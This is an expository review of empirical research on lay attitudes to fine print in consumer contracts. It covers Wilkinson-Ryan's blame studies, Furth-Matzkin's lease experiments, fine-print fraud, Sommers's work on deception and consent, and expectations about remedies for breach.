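Wilkinson-Ryan also writes that most people regard consent to fine print as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms. But none of her five experiments compares the two directly, and she describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In a 2011 study by Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman, participants thought breaking a clear term was equally wrong whether it came from a standard form or from negotiation.

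### The same policy inside and outside a contract

*The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2017) tested one way in which fine print might do harm even if nobody reads it. Defenders of mandatory disclosure sometimes argue that it can't. Participants recruited in person by a University of Pennsylvania laboratory read about a company's policy towards its customers, which was described to some as a standard term in a form contract and to others as a company policy available on the firm's website.

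People were more likely to think a harsh policy was legally enforceable, and more likely to think it was morally defensible, when it was in the contract than when it was only on the website. Wilkinson-Ryan got the same results with a second sample, from the general population.

Participants' legal judgments may have been reasonable, since a company has a better case for enforcing a rule in the contract a customer accepted than one on a web page she never agreed to. Wilkinson-Ryan chose policies that a customer could plausibly challenge in either place, but participants may reasonably have thought that a challenge would be harder if the policy was in the contract. Their moral judgments are harder to justify, because moving a harsh rule into a document that customers don't read doesn't make it less harsh and hardly makes them more aware of it.

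Psychologists have found a similar effect in other settings, which they call the fair process effect. In a classic experiment, researchers gave participants unequal numbers of tasks and let some of them comment on the assignment. Participants could see that the comments changed nothing, but those who had commented still thought the procedure was fairer and their own workload more acceptable. Wilkinson-Ryan suspects that clicking "I agree" has a comparable effect on how people see a bad deal. If so, a company could make its policies look more legitimate just by adding them to its standard form.

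### Lease terms with no legal force

Some leases contain terms that the law forbids. In Massachusetts, for example, a clause that excuses a landlord from liability for his own negligence is void. Furth-Matzkin's *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017) examined 70 leases from the Boston area and found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of them (73%) and an unlawful disclaimer of the landlord's liability in 16. Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021) reports on a study, then the largest of American housing leases, that found a sharp rise in unenforceable clauses over 20 years.

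Courts presume that everyone knows the law. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* explains that some have concluded from this that a false statement about the law can't deceive anyone, but it calls the presumption a legal fiction. Furth-Matzkin's 2019 experiments show that the presumption is far from true.

She recruited 397 Massachusetts residents on Mechanical Turk. Nearly half were renting, and most of the others had rented before. Participants imagined finding an apartment in Boston, then read and signed one of three leases that differed in a single clause. One lease said the landlord was liable for damage caused by his negligence, as the law provides. Another said he was not liable for any damage, even if he had been negligent. The third had a clause about keys and locks instead.

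Participants then read that they had complained to the landlord about a leaking roof. Two months later, rain came through it and damaged their television, which would cost $200 to repair or $400 to replace. Participants described in their own words what they would do. Two coders who didn't know the study's purpose sorted the answers, identifying people who would pay without first talking to the landlord or looking for more information.

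Tenants whose lease contained the unlawful disclaimer were about eight times as likely to bear the cost themselves as tenants whose lease stated the law correctly. That ratio probably overstates the effect of adding such a clause, because most landlords who dropped it might leave the subject out of the lease rather than state tenants' rights. But tenants with the disclaimer were also significantly more likely to pay than tenants whose lease did not address the subject.

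Unlike many real tenants, the participants had read their lease minutes earlier. But a clause can still hurt a tenant who didn't read it before signing. In a survey of Massachusetts tenants, 51% of those who had had a problem with their rental said it led them to look at the lease. A tenant who first opens her lease when the roof leaks may find a clause that says she has no claim.

Tenants also cannot be relied on to discover their rights for themselves. In a second experiment, tenants whose lease contained an unenforceable clause were less likely to look for information online than those whose lease did not address the issue. Even when they did search, the clause still affected what they believed about their rights. A third experiment gave tenants accurate information about their rights, which significantly reduced the clause's effect. Furth-Matzkin warns that legal notices may work less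 well outside an experiment, where people have more to read and less time to read it.

### Knowing what one has agreed to

A person can feel bound by a contract without knowing what it requires. Arbitration clauses are a good test of this because they are common and send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court, often barring customers from joining class actions. According to Current Affairs, a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study found that people shopping for credit cards looked at rewards, fees and interest rates, but either didn't know whether an offer included an arbitration clause or didn't consider it.

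In a 2015 study, Jeff Sovern and colleagues showed 668 American consumers a typical credit card contract with an arbitration clause in bold type. Only 43% recognized that the contract contained such a clause. Of those, 61% believed that a court could still decide a dispute too large for small claims court. Fewer than 9% of all respondents understood both that the clause was there and that it would keep them out of court. Ordinary customers probably know even less, since the respondents had the contract in front of them and were answering questions about it.

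Roseanna Sommers reached similar conclusions in a 2024 *PLOS ONE* study, which Hoffman summarizes in *Consumers' Unreasonable Textual Expectations*. Consumers told her that they generally don't read the fine print and don't realize they are agreeing to arbitration. They underestimated how common arbitration clauses are and assumed they had no real choice about accepting them. They also wrongly believed that they could still go to court after signing. Some contracts let customers opt out of arbitration soon after signing, but customers didn't understand how this worked.

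Explaining an arbitration clause may have little effect on whether people accept it. In experiments by Farshad Ghodoosi and Monica Sharif, described in a Jotwell review, most people who could opt out of arbitration didn't, even after reading that it meant giving up the right to go to court. Yet people were less likely to pursue a claim if it had to go to arbitration. Perhaps a dispute seems too unlikely to worry about when they sign, like a fee for a third late payment.

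Tenants thought a void clause had taken away a right they still had, while credit card customers made the opposite mistake about arbitration, thinking they still had a right that a valid clause had taken away. Laypeople therefore don't always assume that whatever is in the fine print is enforceable. *The Error Theory of Contract* (2018) describes false beliefs about contract law as pervasive but uneven, and notes that people who hold one sometimes don't hold others.

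The two kinds of mistake may have different causes. A disclaimer that says "the landlord is not liable" is easy to understand, and a tenant who reads it only has to decide whether to believe it. To understand an arbitration clause, a customer must know what arbitration is and that it replaces a lawsuit instead of coming before one. Many people apparently don't know this. Ghodoosi and Sharif's results suggest that they would defer to the clause if someone explained it to them.

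### How experience with contracts matters

People's attitudes to a contract like Kevin's credit card agreement may depend on the kinds of contract they are used to. Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell (2024), in *Contracts for Everyone*, surveyed a representative sample of thousands of Americans about the deals they make at home, at work and online. They found three broad patterns. "Old World" contracts include property deals, large loans and sales of goods. "Real World" contracts are the ones people are stuck with to get by. "New World" contracts include cryptocurrency, gig work and other digital deals. People's experience of each kind varied with their race, gender, age and wealth.

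The researchers report that this experience affects what people think contract law means. Hoffman's explanation fits the idea that people learn lay formalism as consumers. Customers routinely see companies apply their terms as written, but someone who drives for a company like Uber may learn that it doesn't always apply its terms exactly as written. People who deal with different companies may therefore draw different lessons.

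A survey can't easily show that people's experience with contracts came before their views of them. Gig workers are probably younger and poorer than people with mortgages, and they might have thought differently about contracts before they started gig work. Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues say that identity and commercial experience shape each other, and they advise researchers to recruit more people from the groups they want to study.

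People also answer questions about contracts in general differently from questions about specific ones. Hoffman notes that they sometimes agree that breaking a contract can be good, but disapprove of it in particular cases. A finding about "fine print" in general may therefore be of little use in predicting how someone would react to a clause in her own lease.

### Why people defer to bad terms

People outside the laboratory also put up with very unfavorable terms. *Justifying Bad Deals* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2020) collects several examples. After the American housing crash, many homeowners owed more than their homes were worth. Most kept paying their mortgages, although some could have saved hundreds of thousands of dollars by defaulting. In California, employees turned down better jobs because their contracts forbade them to work for a competitor, although such clauses are plainly unenforceable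 there.

A mistaken belief about the law could explain how the California employees behaved, and it fits the responses of the tenants with the leaking roof. Warren Mueller's 1970 study of tenants found that many assumed their lease terms were enforceable when courts had already held otherwise. Mueller suggested that they made this understandable mistake because they couldn't see why anyone would fill a lease with terms that had no legal effect. If people defer to such terms because they misunderstand the law, correcting them should help, and in Furth-Matzkin's third experiment it did.

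But this can't be the whole explanation. People who merely expected a court to enforce Kevin's fee could have said that he was stuck with it, without saying that he was to blame. The homeowners' contracts really were enforceable, but walking away was still cheaper for many of them. Surveys and experiments suggest that they stayed partly because they saw the loan as a moral obligation. (They also had ordinary reasons to stay, such as their credit record and not wanting to move.)

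Wilkinson-Ryan proposes that people defer partly because they would like the system to be fair. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame the victims of misfortune because undeserved suffering is uncomfortable to think about. Consumers have little control over the contracts they sign, so they may find it comforting to think that the terms are reasonable and that agreeing to them means something. This would explain why customers side with companies against people like themselves, even though people are usually biased in their own favor. It also suggests that people should defend a term more readily when it seems inevitable, because they can only change how they feel about it. If the motive is a wish to defend the existing order, its strength should depend on people's politics.

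Her second experiment in the 2014 article tested a simpler prediction, that people will see more consent once a term has hurt someone. The 149 participants each read two stories. In one, George buys home insurance that doesn't cover possessions worth over $5,000 unless he reports them, and he owns baseball cards worth far more. In the other, Jill buys a car with a warranty that excludes vandalism. Neither has read the details. The stories ended there for half of the participants. The others also read that a leak from the apartment upstairs ruined George's cards, and that someone scratched Jill's car with a key.

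| Story | Consent rating, no harm (1 to 7) | Consent rating, harm | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| George's insurance | 4.80 | 5.20 | 0.053 |
| Jill's warranty | 4.66 | 5.55 | 0.0005 |

George and Jill did the same thing in both versions, so the harm shouldn't affect whether they consented. The result for Jill is strong, but the one for George is borderline and could be chance. It is less clear that a wish for fairness explains these results. If participants were blaming the victims to protect their faith in the market, they should also have thought less of George and Jill. They did rate them as slightly less responsible, cautious and likable after the harm, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Participants may instead have learned from the accident what the clause was for, and then taken "consented to the term" to mean something closer to "has to live with the term".

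A third explanation is that people blame the customer because that is the easiest thing to think of. They can easily imagine Kevin reading his contract, but few have ever drafted one, so they find it harder to imagine how a company might have written it differently. Wilkinson-Ryan tested this with 212 people who read about Ben, an online shopper who clicked "Agree" without opening the privacy policy and then started getting letters from lenders because the store had shared his address. In one version, sharing addresses was the company's default policy. In the other, the company had recently changed its policy and now shared them.

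In the first version, participants blamed Ben about half a point more than the company (4.83 and 4.33 out of 7). In the second, they blamed the company slightly more than Ben (4.91 and 4.61). This shift in relative blame is statistically significant (p = 0.043), though neither rating changed significantly alone. Mentioning the change may have reminded people that the company had a choice. It may also have made the company seem greedier for having just started selling its customers' addresses than if it had always done so.

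Reminding people how much fine print there is had a similar effect. Wilkinson-Ryan recruited another 123 participants and asked some of them to estimate how many disclosures an average person meets in a day, counting everything from drug side effects to the warning at the start of a DVD. The median guess was ten. Participants who made the estimate then put less responsibility than the others did on customers who had missed a clause in a privacy policy, a car warranty or a notice from a credit card company. The differences were small, between 0.20 and 0.33 points, and were statistically significant for the privacy policy but just short of significant for the warranty. Those who made the estimate were also less sure that they would have read the privacy policy themselves.

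Self-blame might keep customers from complaining even when they have a good case. People who believe they read more than others do can blame Kevin without feeling they are blaming themselves. It is uncertain how they would react if they had missed the clause themselves, because Wilkinson-Ryan's participants were mostly judging somebody else. In a study of accident victims, those who thought they could have avoided the accident blamed themselves more, whatever they thought had caused it. A customer who finds a fee on page nine could always have avoided it by reading that page, so she may be as hard on herself as Wilkinson-Ryan's participants were on Kevin.

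## Whether people see consent when the buyer was deceived

Some customers sign a contract because a seller promised them the opposite of what it says, whereas nobody lied to Kevin about his credit card fee. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, give the example of Vertrue, a company that sold club memberships over the phone with a "free trial period". The fine print allowed it to charge customers the full price if they didn't cancel in time. Vertrue did this for over two decades and had to pay nearly $30 million to more than 500,000 people.

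### What the law does with contradictory fine print

Under American law, a customer in this position can usually cancel the contract for misrepresentation if she was justified in relying on what the seller told her. Some sellers add a clause stating that she relied on no promises outside the document, but courts often let her sue for fraud anyway. All fifty states also have statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices, and many don't require her to prove that the seller meant to deceive her. A 2017 draft of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts would have gone further by presuming that a standard term is deceptive if it contradicts what the company said earlier.

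Customers don't always win, however. In *Davis v. G. N. Mortgage Corporation* (2005), a loan officer told borrowers that they would owe a penalty for early repayment only during the first two years, but the contract said five. A federal appeals court sided with the lender, holding that the borrowers had a duty to read the contract and weren't justified in relying on what the officer told them. Omri Ben-Shahar, who reviewed the fine-print research for Jotwell, describes the law as more favorable to customers, writing that fine print can't negate a seller's promises. That may be the general rule, but it isn't unreasonable for a layperson to expect to lose such a case.

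### Laypeople and lawyers on the same lie

In the first of their four studies, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers compared 57 laypeople from Mechanical Turk with 57 students and graduates of the Harvard and Yale law schools. Both groups read about William, who is buying a car. A salesperson tells him that a payment plan will let him pay off the loan "without incurring any fees" and shows him a flyer for "No Fee Financing". William signs the paperwork without reading it. Under its terms, the dealer will charge him $2.99 for every payment, or several hundred dollars over five years. He would not have signed if he had known about the fees.

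| Statement | Laypeople who agreed | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably require William to pay the fees | 84% | 51% |
| William consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to require him to pay them | 32% | 21% |

The two groups' average ratings differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on what a court would do and 0.6 on consent, but the difference on fairness could be due to chance. So laypeople mostly thought that the charge was unfair but that William still had to pay it.

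Half of the legally trained group also expected the court to side with the dealer, and 61% of the group were still students. The researchers acknowledge that people at a Harvard or Yale reunion also differ from Mechanical Turk workers in many ways besides legal training. In another version of the story, the paperwork didn't mention the fees, and people were less likely to think that William had to pay, that he had consented, or that it would be fair to charge him. The legally trained gave lower ratings overall, but the researchers found no sign that this difference was smaller among them, so the fee clause apparently influenced them too.

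### Whether people would complain

In the second study, 100 laypeople read about Jennifer, whose car dealer tells her that a payment plan will save her money. The plan actually costs her money, because the dealer takes $2.99 from her bank account every two weeks. The contract she signed discloses this charge in one version of the story and doesn't mention it in the other. Leaving the plan early costs $200 in both versions. Participants wrote what they would do in her place, and three coders who didn't know the study's purpose sorted the answers.

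| What participants would do | Contract discloses the fee | Contract doesn't mention the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and move on | 73% | 15% |
| Take legal action | 10% | 57% |
| Complain to the company or take other non-legal action | 8% | 32% |
| Damage the company's reputation, for example with bad reviews | 10% | 13% |

The clause greatly reduced people's interest in suing or complaining. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also conclude that fine print discourages customers from telling others what happened. That would matter because many scholars expect bad publicity to keep sellers honest. But the table gives little support for this conclusion, since about five people in one group and six in the other mentioned harming the company's reputation. The question was open-ended, so some who planned to sue might also have written a bad review if someone had suggested it.

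This study can't show how much of the effect comes from an irrational deference to text, because the two versions give Jennifer different legal cases. If the contract doesn't mention the fee, the dealer has no right under the contract to charge it, and she can object without proving what the salesperson told her, but if the contract does mention it, her case depends on proving the lie. People therefore have good reason to be more confident about suing when the contract doesn't mention the fee.

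### Separating the lie from the text

The third study solves this problem by adding a group in which nobody lied. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers recruited 151 people, each of whom read three stories, about a phone plan, a car loan and a mortgage. In the phone story, Melissa buys an international calling plan that the company advertises as "Unlimited World". She clicks through a policy without reading it, and the company later charges her for exceeding 1,000 minutes a month. There were three versions:

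- The company advertised unlimited calls, and the policy contained the 1,000-minute limit.
- The company advertised unlimited calls, and the policy didn't mention a limit.
- The policy contained the limit, and the company never advertised the calls as unlimited.

Participants judged whether a court would make Melissa pay, whether she had consented, whether she had fair notice, whether it was fair to charge her, and whether she could reasonably assume she wouldn't have to pay. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning the customer was more bound to pay.

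| Story | Lie and fine print | Fine print without a lie | Lie without fine print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plan | 4.90 | 4.83 | 2.14 |
| Car loan | 4.04 | 4.34 | 2.05 |
| Mortgage | 4.58 | 4.76 | 2.84 |

When the seller lied, adding the clause raised the score by 1.7 to 2.8 points. When the contract contained the clause, adding the lie changed the score by at most 0.3 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. In the second comparison, both customers signed the same text, and participants gave almost no weight to the fact that only one of them has a fraud claim.

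These scores come only from the first story each person read, which leaves about 15 people in each group, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of half a point. Combining the stories raises the groups to about 50 people, and the result is the same. The average consent rating was 4.98 whether or not the seller had lied. The lie did make people think it was more reasonable for the customer to assume there would be no fee (4.56, compared with 4.06), but they didn't think she was less bound.

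The lie also affected what people said they would do about the phone plan. When the company had advertised unlimited calls, 52% said they would take some action against the charge and 32% said they would take legal action, compared with 25% and 10% when it hadn't. With about 50 people in each group, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The lie made little difference in the other two stories. With the lie, 38% said they would act over the car loan and 26% over the mortgage, compared with 35% and 23% without it.

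One possible reason is that Melissa could show a court the advertisement, while the car salesperson and the loan officer only spoke to their customers. The researchers point out that people felt equally bound after written and spoken lies, so worries about proof can't fully explain why they thought the customer had to pay. But such worries may still affect whether people think it's worth complaining. In the dispute over "unlimited data", a customer who kept the advertisement might be less easily discouraged than these studies suggest.

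### Telling people about the law

Accurate legal information had weakened the effect of void clauses on Furth-Matzkin's tenants. In the fourth study, the researchers tested whether it also helps customers whom a seller has deceived. In this study, 300 people from Prolific read about William's car loan. The salesperson lied in every version. One group read that the paperwork didn't mention the fees, and a second read that it did. A third group read about the same fee clause and then learned that in William's state, a person who relied on a seller's deceptive statement may be able to get out of the contract, even if the written terms contradict that statement.

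| Average agreement or likelihood (1 to 7) | No fee clause | Fee clause | Fee clause and legal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would take this to court | 5.51 | 3.81 | 5.05 |
| A court would require William to pay | 2.77 | 5.25 | 3.29 |
| William consented to the fees | 1.78 | 4.15 | 3.53 |
| It is fair to require him to pay | 1.64 | 3.15 | 2.32 |

The information removed about four-fifths of the clause's effect on what people expected from a court, and almost three-quarters of its effect on their willingness to sue. It removed only about a quarter of the effect on consent, and that change was barely significant (p = 0.043). Participants' own descriptions of what they would do changed in the same direction. Legal action appeared in 52% of the answers from people who had the information, compared with 15% from those who read about the clause without it. (The reported group sizes for these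 written answers add up to 319, more than the 300 people recruited, so the percentages may contain an error.)

The averages leave out people who misunderstood the story or didn't believe the legal information, but including them hardly changes the results. The researchers accept that the information might work less well outside an experiment, as Furth-Matzkin also warned in her study of leases. They recommend that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission do most of the enforcement, although these agencies often depend on complaints too.

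Ben-Shahar asks in Jotwell why the researchers tested a form of disclosure that they expected to work poorly outside the laboratory. He is right that the study provides little evidence of how well a public information campaign would work. It was still worth doing, because it shows that much of people's reluctance to sue comes from their beliefs about the law.

### Deception and consent outside contracts

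Sommers has also tested whether people see consent after a lie when there is no fine print. Judges and philosophers usually hold that agreement obtained by fraud isn't consent, because a person can't decide for herself if someone has misled her about what she is deciding. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave American adults short stories in which one person gets another to agree to a proposal by lying about a fact that would have made her refuse. Participants rated how fully the deceived person had consented, from 0 to 100.

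| Setting | The lie | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | The seller says there are no termites | 48 | 73.3 |
| Surgery | The surgeon says that insurance will cover the operation | 97 | 66.6 |
| Police search | Officers looking for guns say they are looking for drugs | 58 | 82.5 |
| Research | The investigator lies about the study's purpose | 51 | 72.6 |
| Sex | A married man says he isn't married | 100 | 77.2 |

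Participants still disapproved of the liars. They rated the married man 13 out of 100 for likability and his behavior 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Sommers repeated all five stories with a nationally representative sample, of whom 231 passed an attention check. Most of them also saw consent in every setting, and the five settings didn't differ significantly.

The termite result conflicts with contract law less than it might seem to, because a seller's lie makes a contract voidable, meaning it stands until the buyer cancels it. Someone can therefore say the buyers consented to the purchase and still think they should get their money back. William's story is a harder test because participants had to say whether he consented to the fee itself, after the salesperson told him there wouldn't be one.

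### Lies about what the act is

People see less consent after some lies than after others. In another experiment, 152 people each read one of three stories about sex. The average consent rating was 78.6 when a man lied about being married, 45.6 when he lied about having HIV, and 25.9 when he let a woman believe he was her boyfriend, although he was the boyfriend's twin brother. The woman in the twin story was willing at that moment, so participants must have considered more than her willingness.

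The twin's lie might count for more because most people care a great deal about whom they sleep with, or because it changes what the act is. Sommers tested these explanations against each other with 604 people and three stories that didn't involve sex. In one, a man buys an item only for the reward points, which he wants for a trip to Europe, and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies to him either about which item he is ordering or about whether the purchase earns points. The man cares much more about the points, but participants saw less consent when the lie was about the item. Results were similar for a tattoo and for a medical examination in which the doctor examined a different body part from the one he had named. Across the three stories, the type of lie explained about 12% of the variation in consent ratings.

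This resembles an old legal distinction between fraud in the factum (deception about what someone is agreeing to) and fraud in the inducement (deception about a reason for agreeing). Two New York kidnapping cases illustrate the distinction. In 1888 a court held that John De Leon had kidnapped a young woman by promising her work as a governess in Panama, when he meant her to work in a brothel. Two years later, another court found no kidnapping when a young man boarded a ship to Mexico for a railroad job that paid far less than promised.

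Critics object that there is no principled way to say what belongs to the act itself. Researchers risk circular reasoning if they call a lie essential because it defeats consent and then say that it defeats consent because it is essential. In a later chapter, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. A test based on the word "by", as in "she lit the room by flipping a switch", predicted people's judgments of consent, but a test based on the phrase "basically doing" did not.

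The distinction can explain why William's agreement to the payment plan holds despite the lie, since a small fee doesn't turn the plan into something else, but not why most laypeople thought he had also agreed to the fee. Without the clause, the same lie produced an average consent rating of only 1.78 out of 7. Lay formalism better explains why people thought he had agreed to the fee. They apparently think his signature still counts and the paperwork determines what he agreed to.

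In *Not What I Agreed To*, the philosophers Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) argue that some people deceived into sex gave valid consent, but not to the act that took place. By the same reasoning, William validly agreed to a plan without fees and never agreed to the plan he got. The ratings suggest that laypeople would accept this description when the contract doesn't mention the fees, but are much less likely to when it does.

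### Why people see consent

Perhaps participants think a person consents whenever she says yes, whatever her reason. Sommers tested this with 101 people who read about Sophia, a patient due to have surgery on her left ankle. Her surgeon could also remove a bunion from her right foot, but she wants it removed only if her insurance will pay. In one version, the surgeon admits that her insurance won't pay, Sophia refuses, and he removes the bunion anyway. In the other, he tells her falsely that it will pay, and she agrees. The average consent rating was 7.7 out of 100 after the refusal and 42.1 after the lie. People also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment when he lied (5.0 out of 7) than when he ignored her refusal (6.2), so her agreement made some moral difference to them.

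This result supports the general finding less strongly than the earlier stories do. The rating of 42 is below the midpoint of the scale. When participants imagined being jurors, 60% said that the lying surgeon had committed battery, compared with 69% for the surgeon who ignored a refusal, and that difference could be due to chance.

Cases of coercion are clearer evidence against the thin concept. Sommers asked 111 people about Ann, who sleeps with Kevin either because he lies about being married or because he threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret. She agrees in both versions, and people in a pilot study had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The average consent rating was 75.7 for the lie and 31.4 for the threat. In another experiment, people saw less consent when Kevin had got Ann very drunk than when he had lied to her.

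In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021) propose an explanation for part of this pattern. They found that laypeople consistently require a person to have the capacity for autonomous decisions, but don't require her to use it when making the decision. Someone who is very drunk temporarily lacks that capacity, while someone who hears a lie still has it. The explanation fits the blackmail story less easily, because a threat doesn't seem to take away Ann's ability to make decisions.

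Sommers didn't run these comparisons with contracts, where a thin concept of consent is more plausible. Most laypeople thought William had consented to the fees, but only a third thought it was fair to make him pay. Some of them may have used "consented" to mean only that he signed a document with the fees in it.

People also don't seem to answer questions about consent just by predicting what a court would do. In the study with legal information, which is the best test of this, participants' expectations of a court fell by almost two points when they learned the law, but their consent ratings fell by only 0.6. The two should have fallen by similar amounts if the consent ratings were just legal predictions.

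Blame is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many of Sommers's participants said the victim should have checked. One said a doctor had once lied to him about whether his insurance covered a procedure, and that he might have had grounds to sue, but "I still consented to the procedure of my own free will". Sommers doubts that blame explains her results, because people could just as easily have blamed Ann for sharing an embarrassing secret or for getting drunk, and they mostly didn't see consent in those stories. However, she didn't measure how much they blamed Ann in each story.

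Blame is a particularly plausible explanation when there is a contract, because the customer could have discovered the lie by reading it. In the third fine-print study, participants thought it less reasonable to rely on the same lie when the contract contradicted it (4.56 out of 7) than when the contract didn't mention the fee (5.88), although the customer hadn't read the contract in either case. None of the four studies tested for blame directly. Researchers could do so by keeping the lie and the clause the same and varying how easily the customer could have read the contract, for example by having the salesperson hurry her past the page.

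## Whether courts should follow ordinary people's views of contract

Laypeople tend to think that fine print binds a customer even after a salesperson has lied about its terms. Judges have a practical reason to care about such views, because a 2024 guide to American consumer contract law refers to what consumers expect. The guide is a Restatement published by the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts. *Consumer Contracts*, the institute's page about the project, explains that these contracts create a risk of abuse because most consumers can't feasibly learn the terms.

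Under section 4(d) of the Restatement, courts should interpret standard terms to fulfill "the reasonable expectations of the consumer". According to LexBlog, a site for legal blogs, the same section also says courts should choose whichever reasonable meaning is worse for the business. A Restatement doesn't bind judges unless their courts adopt it.

According to McCoy (2025), *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, the drafters originally had a different plan for protecting consumers. They included Ben-Shahar, who proposed the survey interpretation method, and Marotta-Wurgler, who had counted how rarely shoppers open a seller's terms. The drafters thought giving consumers notice of fine print was pointless. Their early drafts would have let courts strike down a grossly unfair term that affected few consumers' decisions to buy, however clearly the company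 had disclosed it. Critics objected that courts had never used such a test and that consumers couldn't afford the expert evidence it would require.

The final version of the Restatement no longer includes the test in its main rules. Under those rules, fine print generally binds a consumer who had reasonable notice of it and a chance to review it, though the consumer can raise defenses that McCoy, who advised on the project, considers hard to prove. The Restatement's position on whether unread terms bind is therefore largely the same as lay formalism. Section 4(d) was a late addition meant to help consumers.

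### Which expectations count

Hoffman doubts that it will always help them. He starts from the official comment on section 4(d), which tells courts to consider the "ordinary behavior and perspective of consumers" who make that type of deal. That makes expectations partly a question of fact, and judges rarely have the facts. In a 1975 Iowa case, a fertilizer company's burglary insurance required visible marks of forced entry made by tools, explosives, electricity or chemicals. A burglar left tire tracks in the mud but no such marks on the outside of the building. The court made the insurer pay because nothing in the negotiations would have led the company to expect this restriction. Hoffman points out that the court reached this view by thinking about the contract, without evidence of what customers expect.

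Hoffman then draws on research showing that people generally believe courts enforce fine print as written. In the studies of deceived customers, people also gave the text more weight than the salesperson's promise. He infers that consumers prefer text to context. As a class, they might want to hold customers to the literal wording of a bad deal, even if each would want to escape her own. A court that honored consumers' actual expectations would then sometimes have to rule for the company.

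This inference is too quick because people may expect a ruling they don't want. Most laypeople who read about William's car loan expected a court to make him pay the hidden fees, but only about a third thought that would be fair.

Neither belief determines what an unclear term means. A person may be certain that courts enforce insurance policies as written and still not know whether "pollution" includes bacteria in sand. Hoffman concedes this, and cites Solan and colleagues' finding that laypeople showed no general preference for or against insurers. In the larger insurance study by Waldon and colleagues, any overall tendency was towards coverage. This evidence gives little reason to think that consumers would lose disputes about unclear wording under section 4(d).

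His worry has more force when the contract's wording is clear. The Restatement's notes endorse cases in which courts let reasonable expectations affect a contract even though its meaning isn't in doubt, especially when the company's own promises created those expectations. But laypeople who read about such promises mostly thought the fine print still bound the customer.

But those participants knew about the clause when they answered, while the customers in the stories didn't know about it when they signed. The buyer of "unlimited data" who never reached page nine expected a fast connection. Once she has read page nine, she may expect to lose in court. Only the first expectation influenced her decision to buy. Section 4(d) also more plausibly protects that expectation, since under the comment courts should consider what the company told its customers and the typical purpose of the deal. A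 survey could measure the first expectation by showing people the advertisement and the sales conversation but not the disputed clause, and asking what service they would expect.

Relying on the second expectation could also be circular. If courts enforced fine print because people expect them to, and people expected it because courts do it, neither the practice nor the expectation would justify the rule. An earlier experiment by Wilkinson-Ryan shows that people's views about enforcement depend on what they think the law already is. Participants read about a customer who challenged a hidden fee in small claims court. Those who learned that the judge had struck down the fee blamed the customer about two points less, on a seven-point scale, than those who didn't learn the outcome. Their support for enforcing the fee was lower by about as much.

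Hoffman suggests that judges could instead ask what consumers ought to have expected, regardless of what they actually expected. Courts often use "reasonable" in this sense. This approach would protect more consumers, but judges would again be relying on their own sense of fairness, which the drafters' use of evidence was meant to limit.

### When people are wrong about the law

Some lay views are mistaken beliefs about what courts do. If a builder abandons a half-finished deck, a court could order him to finish it (specific performance) or to pay damages, usually enough to put the homeowner where she would have been if he had kept his word. American courts normally award damages. They order performance mainly for land, unusual goods such as heirlooms, and promises not to do something.

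*The Error Theory of Contract*, by the law professor Matthew Seligman, includes a survey of 1,003 people chosen to represent American adults. They imagined that a builder had broken a contract to build them a deck in time for a family reunion. They chose between money and performance as the remedy, first for this case and then for breach of contract in general, and rated their confidence. On the general question, 31% wrongly chose performance, and another 18% correctly chose money but had little or no confidence in their answer. Seligman describes between a third and a half of people as holding the false belief, but the higher figure includes those who answered correctly but were unsure.

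For the deck itself, only 23% chose performance. Seligman had expected this answer to be more common when Jones left for a better-paid job than when he left to avoid a loss, because people think the first is morally worse. Instead, 14% chose it when he left for profit and 32% when he left to avoid a loss. So people don't simply assume that the law orders performance whenever a breach seems especially wrong. On the general question, people with less education made more errors, and more than half of those who hadn't finished high school chose performance.

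Seligman's questions named both remedies, so anyone who had never thought of damages learned about them from the survey. *Expecting Specific Performance* (Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell 2023) avoided this by asking an open question. Its 150 participants read about John, who signs an agreement to sell his used Toyota to Bill for $15,000 and then decides to look for a higher price. Bill would have to pay at least $17,000 for a similar car. Participants wrote what a judge would or should do. About 75% wrote that John would or should have to sell Bill the car, and about 10% described damages.

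A second study tested how firmly people hold this belief. Another 1,010 people each read two of five stories about broken contracts and estimated the chance that a court would order performance. Half also read that the court could order payment instead.

| Broken contract | Estimated chance of performance, damages not mentioned | Estimated chance of performance, damages mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Building a deck | 62.7% | 43.7% |
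| Selling a used car | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| Promise not to work for a competitor | 60.1% | 44.0% |
| Merger of two car dealers | 57.8% | 50.5% |
| Renting out an event space | 59.6% | 49.7% |

All five drops were statistically significant. In the deck story, more than 60% of participants who read nothing about damages put the chance of performance at 60% or higher, compared with about a third of those who read about damages. The second group learned only that damages are possible, not that they are the usual remedy. Some may have taken the mention as a hint about the right answer. Participants also read that the homeowner in the deck story had asked the court to make the builder finish, which may have raised the estimates in both groups.

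Wilkinson-Ryan and colleagues conclude that many people expect performance only because they haven't considered anything else. But a sizable minority keep expecting it. A third still did in the deck story, close to the 31% in Seligman's survey, where everyone saw both options. The researchers add that these people may be right. Nobody knows how often people in contract lawsuits end up seeking performance, and the legal scholar Douglas Laycock has long argued that courts order it more often than the textbooks suggest.

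### What false beliefs do to consent

Seligman thinks that such mistakes undermine a leading justification of contract law, which is that the state may hold people to their contracts because they chose to be bound. Charles Fried bases this justification on the act of promising, and Randy Barnett bases it on consent to legal enforcement. Economic theories instead justify contract law by its good effects.

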